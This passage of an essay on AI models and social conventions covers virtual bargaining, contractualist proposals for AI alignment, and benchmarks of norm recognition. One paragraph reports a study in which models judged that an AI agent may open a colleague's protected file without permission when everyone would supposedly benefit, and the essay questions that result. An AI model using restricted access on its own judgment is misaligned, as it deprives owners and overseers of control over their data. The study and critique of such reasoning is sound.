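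- *Accepting the refusal* has an expected cost of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8.
- *Pressing the guest* has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3.0.

The host should accept the refusal, but the margin is narrow. Pressing becomes better once the probability of a ritual refusal exceeds 10/14, or about 0.714, so a model that overestimated this probability by two percentage points would give the opposite advice. Wrongly accepting is also less harmful than wrongly pressing, since its harm is at most 4. But a host who always chose the less harmful error would sometimes do more harm on average. At a probability of 0.8, the expected harm is 3.2 from accepting and 2.0 from pressing.

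A question that settled the matter would reduce the expected loss from 2.8 to zero, so it would be worth asking as long as the awkwardness counted as a loss of less than 2.8.

But the guest's answer follows the same convention as her refusal. Suppose half of the ritual refusers say no again when the host asks whether they are sure. Of every 100 guests who refuse, 35 now admit that they would like some food, 35 repeat their refusal out of politeness, and 30 repeat it because they mean it. The host should still accept a second "no". He is then wrong only about the 35 polite guests, for an average loss of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4. Asking therefore reduces the average loss from 2.8 to 1.4, half the reduction that frank answers would have given. If all the ritual refusers repeated their refusal, asking would not reduce the loss at all.

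The host can learn more by asking someone whom the ritual doesn't bind, such as the guest's sister, or by asking about food a week earlier, before any is being offered. A model can also ask its user how well the host knows the guest and whether she has come straight from work, since the host can answer these questions without any ritual.

### What would the parties agree to?

Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, propose that when people can't talk, they choose what they would agree to do if they could bargain openly. In their formal sketch, people first rule out any agreement that one party could exploit at the other's expense. From the rest, they pick the one that gives the highest product of the parties' gains over having no agreement.

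Suppose Ada and Ben plan to meet for dinner but cannot reach each other beforehand. Luigi's is worth 10 to Ada and 1 to Ben, Fabio's is worth 5 to each, and they get nothing if they miss each other. Luigi's has the higher total, 11 against 10, but Fabio's has the higher product of gains, 5 × 5 = 25 against 10 × 1 = 10. Misyak and Chater would expect both to go to Fabio's, because each knows that Ben would not have agreed to Luigi's.

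Virtual bargaining also differs from standard game theory in which agreements it allows. Misyak and Chater added a third move to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a "boobytrap", which works like cooperation but costs 1 unit and severely punishes a partner who betrays. Each player gets 30 if both cooperate, 20 if both betray and 29 if both set traps. Two traps are not an equilibrium, because either player could gain a unit by cooperating instead. But that switch would not hurt the other player, so virtual bargaining does not count it as exploitation and allows the agreement. In their experiment, people's choices fitted virtual bargaining better than the standard prediction that both would betray.

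In *Unwritten rules*, Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues (2014) argue that society's unwritten rules emerge from an ongoing process of virtual bargains. If so, virtual bargaining is especially useful where no convention exists yet. In two experiments with 125 and 133 people, Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024) found that their model of virtual bargaining fitted people's choices in a changing coordination game better than the alternatives they considered.

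What a model should do depends on what the parties know in common. In *How could we make a social robot?*, Chater (2023) describes experiments in which a sender sees which of three boxes contain bananas and which contain scorpions. Both players gain points for bananas and lose points for scorpions. The sender may put only one token on one box. When both players know that there is only one banana, the token means "open this one". When both know that there are two bananas and one scorpion, senders usually mark the scorpion and receivers open the other two boxes. Strangers make this switch without discussion. But when senders know that the receiver doesn't know there are two bananas, they mark the scorpion much less often.

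Omar's private adjustment for Carla's lateness failed for the same reason. Each of them based a plan on something they knew about the other. Chater thinks virtual bargaining is hard for AI because it depends on common knowledge. People can assume that other people's minds and upbringing resemble their own, but a machine can't assume this about people. He was writing about GPT-3 and its immediate successors. Today's models are far more capable, but GPT-5's trouble with human partners in the tangram games still supports his concern.

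### Should AI systems simulate agreements?

People also seem to use virtual bargaining to judge when they may break a rule, as Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) argue in *When rules are over-ruled*. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems do the same. *Contractualism* is a family of theories on which right conduct depends on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. In one of their examples, a town bans noise after ten at night, but every neighbour has been invited to a New Year's party and agreed to it. A system that understood the ban as a rough substitute for the neighbours' agreement could recognise the party as an exception.

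Simulating an agreement takes time and computation, so the proposal lets a system choose between methods. It should pick the method *m* that maximises

E[ ∏ Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ) ]

Here *x*ₘ is the arrangement the method produces, Δ*u*ᵢ is what person *i* gains from it compared with no cooperation, ∏ multiplies the gains together, and *C* measures the resources the method uses. Following a rule uses few resources and is usually good enough. Simulating a negotiation or asking people uses more, so it is worthwhile only if the extra information is likely to lead to a sufficiently better arrangement. The same reasoning applies to the decision about asking the guest.

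Levine and colleagues tested part of this on 240 invented cases, such as whether an AI agent may open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. In the easy half, following the rule and simulating a negotiation gave the same answer. In the hard half, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule. Models prompted to follow rules wrote short answers but got many hard cases wrong, while models prompted to simulate a negotiation wrote the most and got nearly everything right. Models that chose their own method had results in between.

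The researchers labelled the cases themselves and took the agreement that would benefit everyone as the correct answer, so models told to look for that agreement were likely to find it. The near-perfect score therefore shows that models can follow the method, but not that the colleague would be happy to learn that an AI had opened the file.

A simulated colleague also can't correct the model. If a model wrongly believes that people in Sudan don't mind lateness, its simulated Omar won't mind either. Virtual bargaining helps a model choose between conventions only when it already understands what each party expects and cares about.

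Philosophers and psychologists have raised further objections, mostly in commentaries on the psychological theory behind the proposal. Stanford and Poulin, in *The difference between street parking and slavery*, argue that people experience moral obligations as imposed from outside, and don't feel free to change them as they could change a bargain. Omar and Carla can have dinner at nine o'clock simply because they both prefer it, so the objection is stronger against using simulated agreements to settle moral questions than against using them to choose dinner times. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, adds that people make moral judgments about animals and future generations that are hard to explain by agreement.

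Unequal parties are another difficulty. Suppose a valley person and a hill person can share 100 if they agree, but otherwise the valley person gets 60 and the hill person gets nothing. The product of their gains is highest when the valley person takes 80 and the hill person 20, since each then gains 20. The method therefore gives most of the money to the person who needs the deal least. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of coercion and deception, but this one involves neither. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that in such unequal cases people rely on principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest.

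In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin, who also co-wrote the AI proposal, suggest a version centred on impartial deliberation. Their version might well give the hill person more. But a model would need to know what impartial people consider fair before it could simulate the agreement, so it could not learn what is fair from the agreement alone.

### Does a model know whom a norm binds?

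Before it chooses a response, a model has to recognise which norms apply to whom. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPEBENCH*, tested this with 3,323 norms and 21 models. They labelled 2,348 of the norms as specific to one of 49 countries and 975 as universal, such as the ban on torture. They distinguish three errors:

- *Scope inflation* treats a specific norm as binding on everyone.
- *Scope deflation* treats a universal norm as a local custom.
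- *Scope displacement* assigns a specific norm to the wrong country.

How often the models made the first two errors depended on the question. These are the lowest and highest rates among the 21 models:

| Question | Inflation | Deflation |
|---|---|---|
| **Is this norm universal or specific?** | 1–8% | 0–70% |
| **Which of these four countries does it come from, or is it universal, or none of these?** | 2–13% | 1–22% |
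| **Is it specifically tied to this country? (asked separately for four countries)** | 3–33% | 0–2% |

Liang and colleagues emphasise that the main error changes from deflation when a model labels a norm to inflation when it judges each country separately. This is true of 14 models. The other seven made more inflation errors than deflation errors in both tasks.

The meaning of "inflation" also changes between the questions. A model inflates a norm in the first question by calling it universal, but in the last by saying yes to any country besides the one on record. Several countries can share a norm that isn't universal. The researchers' example of a specific norm is the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. People in Japan also follow this rule, so a model that correctly said yes to both countries would be counted as inflating the norm.

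In line with this, every model answered yes more often for a neighbouring country than for distant ones, though confusion between neighbours would produce the same pattern. People who took the test made the error for only 8 percent of norms, compared with 33 percent for the worst models, which suggests that shared norms don't account for all of those models' errors. A low inflation rate isn't always a sign of knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, but it also answered no for the recorded country 78 percent of the time.

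In a final task, GPT-5.5 turned the norms into 5,671 mistaken statements, and each model had to say whether each statement was accurate. GPT-5.5 then judged the replies, counting a reply as harmful if it accepted the mistake or added another. The six models that had labelled norms best, all at least 97 percent correct, gave harmful replies to 40 to 42 percent of the statements. Across all the models, labelling accuracy was unrelated to the rate of harmful replies.

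Those six models accepted the mistake, which counted as a harmful reply, for about 10 percent of the statements that presented a local norm as everyone's duty, about 60 percent of those that named the wrong country, and over 70 percent of those that presented a universal norm as local. Statements of the first kind are plainly false, but the others may be true. A norm moved from one country to its neighbour may hold in both, and "Norwegians believe that nobody should be tortured" is true, even if it is odd to single out Norwegians. Some of the "harmful" replies were therefore probably correct.

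Two models from other companies rejudged a sample of the replies and largely agreed with GPT-5.5, so favouritism by the judge is not a serious worry. But the judges were told that each statement contained a deliberate error, so their agreement can't show whether it did. In addition, a single model wrote all the statements.

The collection also leaves out many of the norms that matter most for guests. Liang and colleagues discarded 23.5 percent of the candidate norms because too few reviewers confirmed the proposed label. Typical examples were hospitality customs, family respect and religious rules about food. People widely share the values behind such norms but express them in local ways, so neither label fits.

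### Two methods for finding the relevant norms

A model can look for the norms that apply to a particular request instead of labelling norms in advance. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used one model to read the request and write down the relevant norms, and a second to answer using those notes. When asked about sunscreen, for example, the second model also suggests suitable clothing. The researchers trained the first model on 1,290 short scenes about 610 norms. In some scenes nobody has acted yet, in others someone follows the norm, and in others someone breaks it, so the model learns to recognise a norm whether or not people are obeying it.

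Human annotators checked replies to 50 requests. An expected norm appeared in 51 percent of the replies written without notes, 73 percent of those written with notes from the trained model, and 75 percent of those written with notes from an untrained model that had seen three examples. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from considering the norms in a separate step, and less from the special training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot resolve conflicts between norms. For Omar and Carla, it might list both rules about lateness and leave the choice to the second model.

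Cheng and colleagues offer a more systematic way to choose by describing each norm with six features: the culture, the situation, whether it governs people's dealings with one another or with an AI, whether it concerns behaviour, belief or language, whether its wording describes or prescribes, and whether law or informal pressure supports it. In Carla's dinner with Diego, the situation is in dispute, so a model could ask only about that. The distinction between people and AI systems matters for Carla's agent, which can't arrive late for dinner but can accept an invitation in a way that Omar finds too casual.

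They also used these features to check models' replies. One model picked the norms relevant to each request, and another checked the reply for violations. When the request named no country, the second model found violations of norms between people in 22 percent of replies from Gemini 2 Flash, 15 percent from GPT-4o and 4 percent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Naming the country lowered Gemini's rate to 16 percent but raised Claude's to 7 percent. These are old models, and no human experts checked the judgments, so the figures mainly illustrate the method.

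None of these studies measured how well models ask for clarification, and some of their scoring methods would discourage it. NORMCRAFT's automatic measures give zero to a reply that makes no claim about norms, so a model that only asked where the user was travelling would fail. ScopeBench requires a verdict of accurate or inaccurate, and counts a non-committal reply as evasive. A better test would include cases like the guest's refusal, let the model ask questions, and apply a small penalty for each one. A good model would then ask only when the answer could change its advice.

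### When should a model decline to follow a convention it understands?

Suppose Leila is about to visit her husband's family, where women customarily eat after the men. She asks a model what to do. It can describe the custom by telling her that the family expects her to wait. If it tells her that she ought to wait, it is endorsing the custom.

A model has good reason to defer to such customs. The people who live with a convention usually know better than an outsider what it does for them and what happens to someone who breaks it. Leila, for example, may care more about a peaceful evening than about when she eats. A model that applied one company's standards to users everywhere would also turn some people's conventions into rules for everyone, which Liang and colleagues call inflation.

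The argument for universal limits is that people can follow a convention without any real choice, as the hill people do when they settle for 40 in every bargain with valley people. Others, such as young children, are affected by conventions they had no part in making. A model that deferred to every established practice would favor the people who benefit from those practices.

Few people would reject either argument entirely, but it is hard to say where the limit lies. In ScopeBench, for example, only 176 of the 975 universal norms come from human rights instruments, while 647 come from test sets that AI researchers built, which have much less authority. Even treaties don't settle everything, as the reservations about reprisals against enemy civilians show. People may also agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. Almost everyone thinks hosts should treat guests well, but people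 disagree about whether pressing food on them is good treatment.

It helps to consider what the user wants the model to do and who would bear the consequences. Leila is asking about her own conduct, so the model can explain what the family expects, how they might react if she sits with the men, and how she could raise the matter beforehand, and then leave the decision to her. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend that users be able to clarify their circumstances, contest a norm and decline advice based on it.

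The case is different when a landlord asks the model to turn away applicants from a group that local landlords customarily refuse, because the harm would fall on the applicants. The model should decline, however well established the practice is. It still needs to understand the practice, since an applicant who asks why nobody replies to her deserves a truthful answer. Similarly, Levine and colleagues propose that a personal agent should follow its user's preferences but never do severe or permanent harm to others.

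It will often be unclear whether a case counts as "severe". If Leila's father-in-law asks a model to help write a message telling her to eat in the kitchen, reasonable people will disagree about whether it should. Here too, the model can consider the consequences of being wrong. If it wrongly refuses to explain a custom, someone like Leila arrives unprepared, but if it wrongly helps to enforce one, it harms someone who never consulted it. A model should therefore be willing to explain almost any convention, but more cautious about helping one person impose it on another.
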